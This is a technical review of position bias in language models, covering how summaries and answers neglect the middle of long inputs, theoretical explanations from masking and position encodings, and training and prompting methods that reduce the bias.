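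The second experiment kept the first and last documents and replaced the documents between them with random ones. The researchers also ran a version with only the first and last documents. The table gives the average of the five scores as a percentage of what each model scored with all the original documents.

| Model | Multi-XScience, first and last only | Multi-XScience, random middle | Multi-News, first and last only | Multi-News, random middle |
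|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 98.4 | 92.4 | 91.3 | 78.1 |
| Llama-2-13B | 98.5 | 98.1 | 93.9 | 86.1 |
| Xgen-7B | 99.8 | 88.9 | 92.7 | 79.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 99.8 | 90.6 | 100.4 | 80.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 96.4 | 95.6 | 92.8 | 89.8 |

Llama-2-13B kept 98% of its score on Multi-XScience even though five of its seven documents were unrelated to the subject. The researchers take this as evidence that models largely ignore the middle of their input. However, the 98% is an average of scores that moved in different directions. Llama-2-13B's A3CU score, which counts facts shared with the reference, fell by 14%, while its SummaC score rose by 9%. BERTScore varied little on this dataset, staying between 82.2 and 83.5 across all models and conditions.

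On Multi-XScience, removing the middle documents and keeping only the first and last lowered the models' scores by less than 4%. Another possible explanation, then, is that the first and last documents contain most of what these scores measure. If so, a model could draw on all seven documents and still lose little when the middle five were removed.

The Multi-News results also indicate that text in the middle of the input affects models, even if they use relevant text there less well. Mistral-7B scored 100.4% with only the first and last articles but 80.2% with random articles between them. If it had ignored the middle, the random articles would have made no difference.

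### A harder test set, and longer inputs

Ravaut and colleagues built *MiddleSum* to measure the problem on realistic documents. They kept only documents in which the earliest sentence matching the reference starts at least 1,200 words in. The set has 225 items, with 25 from the television transcripts and 50 from each of the other four long collections. All the models scored noticeably lower on it than on random samples of the same size.

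The name is a little misleading, because the important material only has to be absent from the opening and could be at the very end. It could also be outside a small context window. The documents average about 11,000 tokens and Llama-2 could take in only 4,000, so some of its low scores must be due to text it never received.

The researchers also tested whether more text improves a summary, by cutting scientific papers and government reports to between 2,000 and 12,000 tokens. Scores levelled off or fell above about 4,000 tokens. Mistral-7B and Xgen-7B did worse at 8,000, although their context windows could hold that much, while GPT-3.5 levelled off at around 8,000. The researchers concluded that the open models of the time did not need more than 4,000 tokens for summarising. That conclusion depends partly on the reference summaries, because a model gets little credit for using the rest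 of a document well if the reference draws mainly on the opening.

### Summarising in blocks

If a model reads the middle of a long text poorly, one remedy is to give it shorter texts. Ravaut and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. Both divide a document of n words into k consecutive blocks, x₁ to xₖ, of at most m words each, so k is n/m rounded up.

*Hierarchical summarisation* summarises each block separately and then summarises the summaries:

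yᵢ = LLM(xᵢ) for i = 1, …, k

y = LLM(y₁, …, yₖ)

*Incremental summarisation* keeps one running summary and updates it with each new block. It starts with an empty summary, y₀:

yᵢ = LLM(yᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) for i = 1, …, k

y = yₖ

A 7,500-word report divides into five blocks of 1,500 words. The hierarchical method takes six requests. In each of the first five, the model summarises one block. If each block summary is 200 words long, the model reads 1,000 words in the sixth request and writes the final summary. The incremental method takes five requests. The model reads 1,500 words in the first and 1,700 in each of the others, which contain the 200-word running summary and the next block.

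Both methods take less computation than reading the report in one go, because the computation for attention grows roughly with the square of the input length. Measuring length in words, the whole report takes 7,500², or about 56 million units, while five separate blocks take 5 × 1,500², or about 11 million. This rough estimate leaves out the extra computation for reading summaries.

A fact can be lost each time text is summarised. Suppose each request keeps a given fact 90% of the time. In the hierarchical method, every fact has to survive two requests, so 81% reach the final summary. In the incremental method, a fact from the last block has to survive only one request, but a fact from the first block has to survive all five, so only 59% of the first block's facts reach the final summary. The hierarchical method treats the blocks more evenly, but text in the middle of the report is still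 in the middle of the input to both requests. Word 3,750, the middle word of the report, is also the middle word of block 3, and that block's summary comes third of five in the final request.

The results on MiddleSum differed by model and document type. The table gives A3CU scores for two models, including scores with a "focus prompt", which is the ordinary prompt plus a request to pay attention to the middle of the text.

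| Model and method | Scientific papers | Medical papers | Government reports | Television transcripts | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, ordinary prompt | 13.6 | 12.1 | 11.7 | 7.3 | 16.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, focus prompt | 13.5 | 13.4 | 10.8 | 7.2 | 14.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, hierarchical | 15.6 | 15.1 | 12.3 | 9.7 | 11.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, incremental | 15.3 | 14.5 | 10.5 | 10.2 | 12.6 |
| GPT-3.5, ordinary prompt | 15.2 | 15.6 | 12.7 | 13.2 | 19.2 |
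| GPT-3.5, focus prompt | 14.5 | 15.6 | 12.3 | 13.6 | 18.5 |
| GPT-3.5, hierarchical | 12.5 | 13.0 | 13.3 | 9.0 | 11.7 |
| GPT-3.5, incremental | 13.6 | 13.2 | 10.9 | 9.1 | 12.1 |

Ravaut and colleagues conclude that working in blocks improves summaries of scientific papers, perhaps because papers are already divided into sections, but harms summaries of other documents. The harm is clearest for news, where both block methods lowered the A3CU score of every model tested. Results were mixed for government reports and transcripts. With GPT-3.5, both methods did worse overall than the focus prompt, which did no better than the ordinary prompt.

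The gains for open models may have little to do with position bias. Llama-2 could read only the beginning of most of these documents in one request, but splitting them into blocks let it read them in full. GPT-3.5 could already fit most of the documents in its window, and it gained nothing. These methods will therefore probably help less than Llama-2's scores suggest when documents fit easily into the window.

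### Whether statements about the middle are less accurate

A summary can cover the middle documents at length and still misrepresent them. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025) tested whether a summary's faithfulness to a document depends on the document's position in the input.

Wan and colleagues first had to separate faithfulness from coverage. Suppose a summary of five documents has five sentences, each an accurate account of a different document. If a judge checks the whole summary against each document separately, each document supports only one sentence in five, so the summary scores 20% every time even though it is fully accurate. Wan and colleagues instead checked each sentence against every document and assigned it to the document that supported it best. A document's faithfulness score then depends only on the sentences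 that seem to be about it.

They applied this to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and four open models, using five collections with five or ten documents or sections per item. On most collections, summary sentences about the middle documents were less faithful than those about the first or last. Mixtral, one of the open models, favoured the start more strongly. In a separate test with 100 documents per item, about 88,000 words in all, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus were weaker in the middle, but Gemini 1.5 Pro was stronger there.

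This method is unreliable for invented statements, because the best match for a summary sentence is close to arbitrary when no document supports it. Wan and colleagues checked for this with a program trained to align summary sentences with source sentences, and they found similar curves.

A bigger worry is the accuracy of the judge, a small model called MiniCheck. The researchers compared its verdicts with human ones using balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on faithful and unfaithful summaries, so guessing gives 50%. MiniCheck averaged 63.3%, but it scored 84.8% on medical papers and only 56.6% on Multi-News, so the curve for medical papers is more trustworthy.

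GPT-4o did little better as a judge, at 64.1%, and its accuracy on Multi-News changed by up to 7.8 points when the researchers reordered the source documents. They recommend checking a summary against each document separately and taking the highest score, so that their order cannot affect the result.

The researchers also reordered the documents before GPT-4o summarised them, placing the ones most similar to the reference summary first, in the middle or last. These are the resulting faithfulness scores:

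| Collection | Original order | Most important first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-XScience | 70.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| Multi-News | 92.2 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| Scientific papers | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Medical papers | 91.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| 100-document sets | 73.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

The middle was the worst place for important material in only two of the five collections. For medical and scientific papers it was the best place, though by less than a point. The largest effect was on the 100-document sets, where putting the important documents last instead of first raised faithfulness by 21.9 points. Wan and colleagues suggest that models concentrate on the end when the input is very long. They also found that, as they added sections of the medical and scientific papers one at a time, faithfulness fell and then recovered.

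Hierarchical and incremental summarisation failed again in this study, with both giving less faithful summaries than the ordinary prompt on every collection when used with GPT-4o. The incremental method tended to keep what it had taken from the first document or switch to the last one, and its summaries sometimes contained no sentences drawn from the middle documents. A third method, in which GPT-4o summarised the documents in every possible order and then merged the results, also did worse than the ordinary prompt. Telling the model to focus on the top or bottom documents helped somewhat, but the model often failed to follow an instruction to focus on the middle ones.

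### Tracing facts instead of words

All of Ravaut and colleagues' results on where summaries draw their content rely on words shared between the summary and the document. This is a crude guide, because a common pair such as "in the" can match anywhere and a paraphrase may not match at all. When a scientific paper states its main finding in both the introduction and the conclusion, word matching can't show which statement the model used, and the summary may be no worse for taking it from the introduction. Ravaut and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of finding the important text would also be suitable.

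One alternative is to change a fact in the source and see whether the summary depends on it. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, have a model calculate how probable a finished summary is, given the source. They then change a single fact, such as 1620 to 1626, and calculate the probability of the same summary again. The effect of the change is

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

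where S is the summary, X is the original source, X′ is the altered one, and ℓ is the average log-probability per token. A summary that gives the date as 1620 should become less probable after the change, so Δ should be large. If the summary omits the date, Δ should be close to zero.

The researchers tested the method on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, in which one summary included a particular fact and the other left it out. When they compared a summary that omitted its fact with one that included it, the method identified the omission 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. The best method that used only the text identified it 64% of the time. But rewording a fact without changing its meaning also altered the probabilities. After the researchers subtracted this effect, the success rate fell to between 59% and 62%. The method therefore responds partly to wording, and the researchers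 tested it only on short extracts.

Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, tested how many key facts from particular passages models included when summarising whole novels. They chose 16 novels, most published after January 2025 so that the models could not have learned them in training. They divided each novel into passages of 4,000 tokens and had GPT-4o list the key facts in each passage at three levels, from its main theme to fine details. They then gave models the whole book, about 100,000 tokens on average, and asked for summaries that answered 814 questions about particular passages. An automatic check counted how many of the key facts appeared in the summaries, and its results matched human experts' judgements on 98% of a sample.

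The six main models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, recalled fewer facts from the middle of a document (20% to 80% of the way through) than from its beginning or end. For fine details, recall was up to 10 percentage points lower in the middle. Larger models recalled more overall, but their recall dropped about as much in the middle as that of smaller models.

These losses are small compared with what the models left out from all parts of the book. On questions about a book's themes and meaning, they recalled 76% to 90% of the main themes but only 11% to 27% of the fine details. For a builder who needs details from a long text, how much a summary leaves out overall is a bigger concern than which part it leaves out. The study also can't separate the effect of position from that of content, because researchers can't reorder a novel's chapters, and the middle ones may be harder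 to summarise for reasons unrelated to their position.

### Asking the model for its evidence

A tester can also have the model copy out the passages that support its summary, and then look them up in the source. Wright, Mujahid and colleagues (2025) did this with five open models and GPT-4o-mini in *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization*. The sources were science-fiction stories, legal decisions, computer-science papers, and large sets of artificial conversations and news.

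All the models tended to underuse the middle of the source, and GPT-4o-mini took a large share of its passages from near the beginning. The material behind the reference summaries was spread evenly through the source in three of the four collections and leaned towards the end in the fourth, the legal decisions. The models' bias towards the opening therefore can't come from reference summaries that share it, as it plausibly could in Ravaut's news collections.

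However, the models copied passages inaccurately. Only 11% of GPT-4o-mini's passages matched the source exactly, though 96% were at least a 50% match. Also, a passage that a model gives as evidence may not be the one it used to write the summary, just as a citation may not show where an answer came from.

Wright and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias with further training. They generated 2,352 artificial documents in separate sections, with questions, summaries and supporting passages. They trained one version of each open model with the sections in their natural order and another with the sections shuffled, so that a section's position no longer indicated whether it was useful.

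Training in the natural order made the models quote more evidence but hardly changed where it came from. Shuffled training spread the evidence more evenly, especially in Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, but produced less accurate quotations than training in the natural order. For Llama 3.1 8B, 44% of quotations matched the source exactly before training, 78% after training in the natural order and 55% after shuffled training. Both kinds of training improved the summaries by similar amounts, so a developer choosing between them has to decide whether even coverage or accurate quotation matters more.

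### Results from newer models

Ravaut tested only models from early 2024 or before, and most of the later studies used models from 2024. Studies of more recent models have found smaller or less consistent effects.

In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write neutral overviews of 40 sets of news articles about abortion. Each set contained one article in favour of abortion rights, one against and one neutral, and the model received them in all six possible orders. The overviews were closer in meaning to whichever article came first, by 0.02 to 0.04 on BERTScore, which has a maximum of 1. Similarity to the second and third articles did not differ. The first article may therefore slightly tilt an overview that is meant to be balanced, but the two other scores, for shared wording and for agreement with the source, showed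 no significant effect.

Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, found that the order of the articles had no significant effect on the quality or political balance of summaries. They tested 13 open models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on sets of political news articles totalling less than 5,000 words. They used one random order and three designed to reveal a preference for the opening. Short inputs have little middle for a model to overlook, so this result doesn't conflict with the problems other researchers found with whole books.

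The newest models appear in Xu, Wu and Chang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs*, but the sources there are short videos. The researchers gave each model four clips, asked for a separate summary of each, and rotated the clips so that each one appeared once in every position. With C₁ to C₄ as the share of the reference content covered at each position, they measured the weakness of the middle as

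(C₂ + C₃)/2 − (C₁ + C₄)/2

A negative result means the model covered the middle clips less well. GPT-5.4's results ranged from −2.0 to 1.5 percentage points over six sets of videos, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from −0.7 to 1.1. Seven of these twelve results were positive, so the two models showed no consistent weakness on the middle clips. Several smaller open models had negative results more often, down to about −5 points.

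Some effects were much larger with only two clips, but they differed by model. On the same short household videos, GPT-5.4 covered the first clip much better than the second, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did the reverse. Chance may explain part of these differences, because each set had only 27 groups of videos and neither effect remained strong with four clips.

None of these studies tests which parts of a long written document a model released in 2026 draws on when summarising it. The nearly flat curves that Li and colleagues found for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 come from short answers to questions, and a model that can find one fact anywhere in its context may still draw on a document unevenly when summarising it.

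A builder can test this by rotating written documents as Xu and colleagues rotated videos. With four documents, four orders can put each one in every position once. The builder lists the facts that each document should contribute and counts how many from each position appear in the summaries. Rotating the sections of a single long report may make it incoherent, so the builder can instead change one important fact at a time, near the start, in the middle and near the end, and check whether each change appears in a new summary.

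## Why the middle is read less well, and what corrects it

Researchers usually attribute models' weaker use of the middle of the context to two parts of the Transformer design that favour text elsewhere. Causal masking, which lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it, favours the start. Position encodings, which mark where each token stands, tend to make nearby tokens count for more, and this favours the end, next to the question.

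### How masking favours the start

A model learns by predicting the next token, so it processes each token without access to later ones. If the context holds twenty documents followed by a question, the model can use the first document when processing every later document and the question, but it can use the nineteenth only when processing the twentieth and the question.

Each further layer increases the advantage of early tokens. Suppose a context has three tokens, and each one spreads its attention equally over itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the third token is an equal mixture of all three, and the second is an equal mixture of the first two. When the third token averages all three again in the second layer, the first token's share rises to ⅓ × (1 + ½ + ⅓), or 61%, while the second has 28% and the third 11%. After a third layer, the first token's share is 79%.

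Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that in a network built only from attention layers, this drift continues as layers are added, with the first token's share approaching 100% whatever the text contains. Real models don't behave like this, and many of them show an advantage at the end of the context that the proof doesn't allow for, so something else must counteract the drift.

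### How distance favours the end

Position encodings are one candidate. ALiBi, the encoding in the MPT models, lowers each attention score in proportion to distance. If a token at position i reads a token at position j, and their contents alone would give the score s, the adjusted score is

s − m(i − j)

where m is a fixed slope. Attention weights depend exponentially on the scores, so each extra token of distance multiplies the weight by e⁻ᵐ. With a slope of 0.001, a token 2,000 places further back gets about 14% of the weight of an equally relevant nearby one.

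Most open models now use RoPE instead. Before attention compares two tokens' vectors, RoPE rotates each vector by an angle proportional to its token's position, so the score depends on the distance between the tokens. Scores tend to fall as the distance grows, though less regularly than with ALiBi.

Duerinckx, Geshkovski and Rossi (2026), in *Kinetic theory for Transformers and the lost-in-the-middle phenomenon*, combined masking and distance decay in a model simple enough to solve. Each token is a point on a circle, and earlier tokens pull on it less strongly the further back they are in the context. The researchers proved that the final token recovers information best from the start and the end of the context, with a single low point in between. The proof assumes random tokens and covers a limited number of layers, which falls as the distance decay weakens.

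### The theory that the bias exists before training

In *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (March 2026), Chowdhury argues that a network has the U shape before any training, even without position encodings. He attributes the advantage at the end to residual connections. Each layer adds its output to the token's existing representation instead of replacing it, so the final token keeps some of its original content.

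Let x be a token's position as a fraction of the context, so that the final token is at 1. Let H be the number of layers, and α the share of each layer's result that comes from attention, with the rest coming through the residual connection. The influence of position x on the final token is then

ρ(x) = (1 − α)ᴴ δ(1 − x) + Σ C(H, r) αʳ (1 − α)ᴴ⁻ʳ (ln 1/x)ʳ⁻¹ / (r − 1)!

where the sum runs from r = 1 to H and C(H, r) is the number of ways to choose r layers from H. The δ term is a spike at the final token, which stands for content that bypassed attention in every layer. The sum covers content that passed through attention in r of the layers, and it grows steeply towards the start.

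The result depends mainly on three assumptions:

- *Uniform attention.* In a network with random weights, no token has a reason to prefer one earlier token to another, so each divides its attention equally. This is also why RoPE makes no difference at this stage, because rotating random vectors leaves them just as random.
- *Causal masking.* Combined with uniform attention over many layers, it produces the rise towards the start.
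- *Residual connections with the same α in every layer.* They produce the spike at the end.

Chowdhury also leaves out the feed-forward layers, but these process each token separately and don't move information between positions.

Uniform attention describes an untrained network well. Chowdhury gave a 24-layer Qwen2 model random weights and measured how strongly its output responded to small changes in each of 2,048 input tokens. The ranking of the positions matched the theory with a correlation of 0.99, and removing RoPE hardly changed it.

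The theory explains the end of the context less well. The spike in influence it predicts there covers only the final token, which in a question-answering prompt belongs to the question or the instructions. Everywhere else the predicted influence falls steadily from start to end, so the last document should have less influence than the middle ones. The theory therefore can't explain by itself why GPT-3.5 did better with the gold document last than in the middle. The size of the spike also depends heavily on α. With 24 layers, the final token accounts for 8% of the total influence on itself if α is 0.1, but less than a ten-millionth if α is 0.5.

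In the trained version of the same Qwen2 model, Chowdhury found that the spike had spread over the last 10% to 15% of the tokens, which is closer to the shape of the accuracy curves. The valley had also deepened, with the ratio of highest to lowest influence rising from about 100 to about 1,000. Ordinary training therefore did not remove the bias from this small model. But Chowdhury acknowledges that influence is different from accuracy, and the nearly flat accuracy curves of the newest large models show that a model can answer well from the middle even though its design favours the ends.

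Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, measured the balance between attention and residual connections in each layer of ten trained models instead of assuming it was constant. They combined these measurements with the effects of masking and position encodings to predict each position's influence. On a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the worst possible), their predictions differed from the measured influence by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.62 for predictions from attention alone. When they strengthened or weakened the attention part of six models, influence shifted in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons. This is the best evidence that residual connections matter in trained models, although most of the texts were only 256 tokens long and they did not test whether influence predicts correct answers.

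The masking argument fits the finding that state-space models without attention showed no advantage for material at the start. But *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reports that in four trained Transformers the preference for recent tokens grew from layer to layer, while the preference for early ones was slight and faded. If masking dominated, the preference for early tokens should have grown with depth. Trained attention is far from uniform, and at least in short texts it seems to outweigh the drift towards the start that masking causes.

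### What the training data teaches about position

Design can't be the whole explanation, because further training can change a model's position curve without changing its design. In November 2026, Ma and colleagues worked out what a model should learn about position from the documents it trains on. Suppose each training example has a question q and a list of documents x, one of which is the gold document. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the document at position j is the gold one is

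rⱼ ∝ π(j) × F₁(xⱼ | q) × G(x₋ⱼ | q, j)

and the results for all positions are scaled to add up to 1. The three factors are:

- π(j), how often the training data has the gold document at position j.
- F₁(xⱼ | q), how probable the text at position j would be as the gold document for this question.
- G(x₋ⱼ | q, j), how probable the other documents would be as distractors in the places where they stand.

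If the gold document is equally likely to be in any position, π(j) is the same for every j. If the distractors are also in random order, G depends only on which distractors are present. An ideal learner's answer would then depend only on the content of the documents and would be the same wherever the gold document stood.

When documents are listed in retrieval order, a passage that looks like an answer is weaker evidence near the top, because the search system puts the most convincing distractors there. Suppose a year that seems to fit the question appears in 60% of gold documents, 40% of first-place distractors and 10% of last-place distractors. A gold document is then 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely to contain such a year as a first-place distractor, and 0.6/0.1 = 6 times as likely as a last-place one. A model that learns this pattern will give the same passage four times as much weight at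 the end of the list as at the start.

To test this, Ma and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B on the same questions and answers with different arrangements of the documents. Distractors in retrieval order tilted the accuracy curve towards the end, and reversing them tilted it back. Putting the gold document only in the second half of the list produced the strongest tilt. Retrieval order had the same effect when the model trained on the dataset's answers instead of answers it had written. The formula predicts the direction of all four results.

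This matters for anyone who fine-tunes a model on search results, because those results are ranked. However, the formula explains a slope, not a U-shaped curve. Ma and colleagues attribute the U in the original model to masking and distance decay, and their account covers what further training adds.

### Training a model to ignore position

Their method, Exchangeable Self-Distillation, applies the formula directly. For each of 3,000 questions, the researchers put the gold document at a random position among 19 shuffled distractors. They had the original model answer the question from the gold document alone, then trained the model to give the same answer when given all twenty documents.

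By default, they dropped the questions that the original model got wrong even with the gold document alone, which left 2,287 for Vicuna-7B. The model did about as well without this filter, even though about a quarter of the training targets were then wrong. Someone using the method therefore needs to know which document holds each answer, but not the answer. They trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights equal to 0.25% of the model, which took 51 minutes on one graphics card.

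The table compares the method with the alternatives on the 452 development questions with twenty documents. All figures are percentages, and "middle" is the average over positions 5, 10 and 15.

| Vicuna-7B | First | Middle | Last | Mean | Worst position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.8 | 52.3 | 63.5 | 56.6 | 51.3 |
| Self-distillation, shuffled | 58.4 | 64.7 | 73.9 | 65.3 | 58.4 |
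| Gold answers, shuffled | 62.2 | 65.2 | 65.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| Gold answers, retrieval order | 53.3 | 65.4 | 67.5 | 63.4 | 53.3 |
| CORD | 52.9 | 66.5 | 69.7 | 64.4 | 52.9 |
| Pos2Distill | 60.4 | 54.3 | 63.7 | 57.4 | 52.7 |

Self-distillation raised mean accuracy from 56.6% to 65.3% and worst-position accuracy from 51.3% to 58.4%, but accuracy at the first position fell from 62.8% to 58.4%. On the 735 held-out questions, mean and worst-position accuracy rose by similar amounts, and the fall at the first position was small enough to be due to chance.

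The method turned Vicuna's U-shaped accuracy curve into a slope that rose from the first position to the last, and the gap between the best and worst positions grew from 12.2 points to 15.5. To find the cause, Ma and colleagues reduced the distances that RoPE encodes within the documents by a quarter, without changing the text or the weights. First-position accuracy rose from 58.4% to 67.7% and last-position accuracy fell from 73.9% to 67.7%, which almost removed the slope. The same change deepened the U in the original model's curve. Distance decay therefore explains Vicuna's slope, but the improvement in the middle came from the training.

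Shrinking the distances also harmed exact copying. When the trained model had to look up random identifiers, its accuracy fell from 90.6% to 73.8%, often because it dropped a character or two. The researchers avoided this by keeping distances normal within each document, moving only the documents closer together, and training the model again with those distances. Its accuracy on the 735 questions was then between 57.7% and 63.0% at all five positions, and it looked up identifiers correctly 92.6% of the time.

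### How the other training methods compare

On Vicuna-7B, fine-tuning on the dataset's gold answers did about as well as self-distillation, provided the documents were shuffled. Its worst-position accuracy was 62.2%, against 58.4% for self-distillation, but the difference could be chance. With the documents in retrieval order, fine-tuning on gold answers reached only 53.3%. For this model, shuffling seems to matter more than the choice of training target.

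Self-distillation has a clearer advantage on Qwen2.5-7B, where mean accuracy was 3.3 to 4.7 points higher than after training on gold answers. It also changed the model less. The gold answers are about two words long, and models trained on them gave very short replies on other tasks too. On LongBench, a set of 16 long-context tasks, Qwen2.5-7B lost 4.4 points after training on gold answers and 1.5 after self-distillation.

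*CORD* (2024) assumes that a search system's ranking contains useful information, and that fully shuffling the documents would teach the model to ignore it. It trains the model to answer consistently when some or all of the documents are reordered, and adjusts how much it shuffles them. Ma and colleagues found no significant difference in mean accuracy between CORD and self-distillation, but on Vicuna-7B, CORD's worst-position accuracy was lower than self-distillation's by 5.5 points on the development questions and 7.6 points on the others.

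This comparison tests the gold document equally often at each position, which favours a model that ignores order, so CORD gains nothing from using the ranking. When Ma and colleagues left the documents in the order a real search returned them, self-distillation still improved Qwen2.5-7B by 4.0 to 5.5 points. They did not report CORD's results under the same conditions, so it is unclear which method works better on real search results.

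*Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias* (2025) introduced Pos2Distill, which trains a model to give the same answer at its weak positions as at its best one. It reports that Llama-3-8B averaged 56.7% over twenty positions after training, close to the 57.9% it scored with the gold document at the best position. When Ma and colleagues tried Pos2Distill on Vicuna-7B, the mean score rose by less than a point. This may be partly because the training target comes from a model whose prompt still contains all the distractors. But they used their own versions of Pos2Distill and CORD, with small adapters and one training run each, so the original methods might do better.

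### Results on larger models

Ma and colleagues applied the same recipe to four sizes of Qwen2.5. These are the changes from the original models with twenty documents, in percentage points:

| Model | Mean | Worst position | First position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +6.5 | +9.1 | +2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +9.4 | +10.6 | +6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +5.8 | +8.2 | +1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +4.5 | +5.3 | +0.9 |

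The gains in mean accuracy and in accuracy at the worst position are all too large to be chance. None of these models lost accuracy at the first position, so the method does not generally cause the loss seen in Vicuna-7B. The gains shrink as models grow from 7 billion parameters upwards, and on a smaller set of web questions the 14B and 32B models did not improve. Several of the newest models already vary by only 2 or 3 points between positions, so they have little to gain from removing position bias.

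The researchers also examined the 20 attention heads that attended most to the gold document in each original model. After training, these heads responded more to a document's content and less to its position. A rival method that trained the heads directly to attend to the gold document increased their attention to it three times as much, but gave no higher accuracy. A model can attend to the right document without using it well, which is a reason for caution about corrections that change only attention.

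### Corrections that need no training

Developers who can't retrain a model can still change the prompt, and those who run an open model themselves can also change how it handles positions.

A builder can place the highest-ranked documents at the start and end of the input, so that five documents ranked 1 to 5 appear in the order 1, 3, 5, 4, 2. This takes almost no extra work and can be done with any model. But the gain can't exceed the difference in performance between the model's best and worst positions, and it depends on the ranking being right. In Ma and colleagues' data, the search had already put the document containing the answer first for about 40% of questions and had left it out of the top 20 for another 15%, so reordering could help with at most the remaining 45%. With real search results, Cuconasu and colleagues found no order that beat random shuffling. The method makes most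 sense when the model has a large measured position bias and the search ranking is reliable, and the builder has to measure the bias again when the model changes.

**Repeating the question.** Causal masking means the model can use only earlier text as it processes each word, so a question that comes only at the end can't affect how it processes the documents. A copy placed before the documents can. Adding one gave perfect scores on the 2023 identifier test but hardly helped with Wikipedia documents, and when Ma and colleagues tried it on Vicuna-7B, it widened the accuracy gap between the middle and the ends. A copy at the end is more clearly useful when the original question is buried among other requests. For ordinary document questions, a copy at the start is worth adding only if a test shows a gain.

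**Rescaling positions.** If distance weakens attention, making distant tokens seem closer should help. *Found in the Middle* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) divided the position numbers that RoPE uses by a fixed ratio. With a ratio of 1.5, a token 3,000 places away counts as 2,000 away. Using one ratio for the whole model helped only a little, and ratios that were too large lowered accuracy. The paper's method, Ms-PoE, therefore gives each attention head its own ratio, between 1.2 and 1.8. The ratio is smallest for heads that already pick out relevant text wherever it is, and largest for heads that mostly attend to the beginning and end.

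Ms-PoE adds little computation, and in the original tests it raised Vicuna-7B's mean accuracy with ten documents from 61.1% to 65.0%, with gains at every position. When Ma and colleagues repeated the test, mean accuracy rose only from 60.9% to 61.3%. Accuracy improved by about 3 points at the weakest position but fell by 2 to 3 at the first and last positions. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) reports that the default settings stopped Mistral-7B from producing normal responses. Ma and colleagues also found that shrinking distances by a different method harmed exact copying. A builder should therefore check names, numbers and quotations, as well as overall accuracy, before using Ms-PoE.

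Sorting by attention moves the documents that receive the most attention from the model to the end of the input. The model generates the first token of an answer, and the software adds up that token's attention to each document. It then reorders the documents by these totals and runs the model again. The usual version does this five times. The method suits models biased towards the end of the input, but it needs access to the attention weights, which commercial services don't normally provide. Zhang and colleagues also object that position biases the attention scores themselves, so the sorting may pick the wrong documents.

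If that bias were the only reason for repeating the sort, correcting for it should make one pass enough. Tang, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (June 2026), using an automated research system to design and run the experiments. For each prompt, the system used the low-scoring documents, which were probably distractors, to estimate how much attention a document at each position would normally get. It then subtracted that estimate from each document's score, or divided the score by it, before sorting. Each context held about 166 documents (28,000 tokens), including one gold document. The table gives accuracy over 600 examples per model.

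| Method | LLaMA-2-7B-32K-Instruct | YaRN-Llama-2-7b-64k |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 72.8% | 35.8% |
| One pass | 94.8% | 47.2% |
| One pass, corrected for position | 94.8% | 55.8% |
| Five passes | 95.5% | 70.7% |

On the LLaMA model, a single uncorrected pass already moved the gold document almost to the end, so the correction had nothing to add. The correction did help on the YaRN model, which is much more strongly biased towards recent text, but it closed only 37% of the gap between one pass and five. The researchers also chose the correction's settings on the same examples they used to test it, which tends to inflate the result, so the true shortfall may be larger.

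The paper does not establish what the extra passes contribute. Each pass may move the gold document to a position the model attends to more reliably, which would make the next sort more accurate. Four more rounds of sorting and answering added less than a point on the LLaMA model, but 23.5 points over a single uncorrected pass on the YaRN model. A builder can try a single pass first and measure whether more passes help.

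## Deciding how much text to supply

Reordering documents or retraining the model does not settle how many documents to fetch. Twenty passages are more likely than five to include the gold document, but a model given twenty may answer correctly less often, even when the gold document is among them. The extra length can itself make the model's answers worse, and some of the added passages may look like the answer. Questions about longer inputs also tend to require combining more facts, which makes them harder at any length.

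### Weighing recall against correct use

*Recall at k*, written R(k), is the share of questions for which the top k documents include the gold document. U(k) is the share of those questions that the model then answers correctly. C is its closed-book accuracy, which stands in for its accuracy when the search misses the gold document. Accuracy with k documents is

A(k) = R(k) × U(k) + (1 − R(k)) × C

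Take an invented model with a closed-book accuracy of 30%. It answers correctly 90% of the time when the gold document is one of five, and 78% of the time when it is one of twenty. The result depends on the search system it works with:

| Search system | Recall at 5 | Recall at 20 | Accuracy with 5 | Accuracy with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80% | 88% | 78.0% | 72.2% |
| Weak | 55% | 85% | 63.0% | 70.8% |

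For the strong system, five documents give 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.78, and twenty give 0.88 × 0.78 + 0.12 × 0.30 = 0.722. Using twenty documents instead of five lowers the result by about 6 points with the strong system and raises it by about 8 points with the weak one, although the model is the same.

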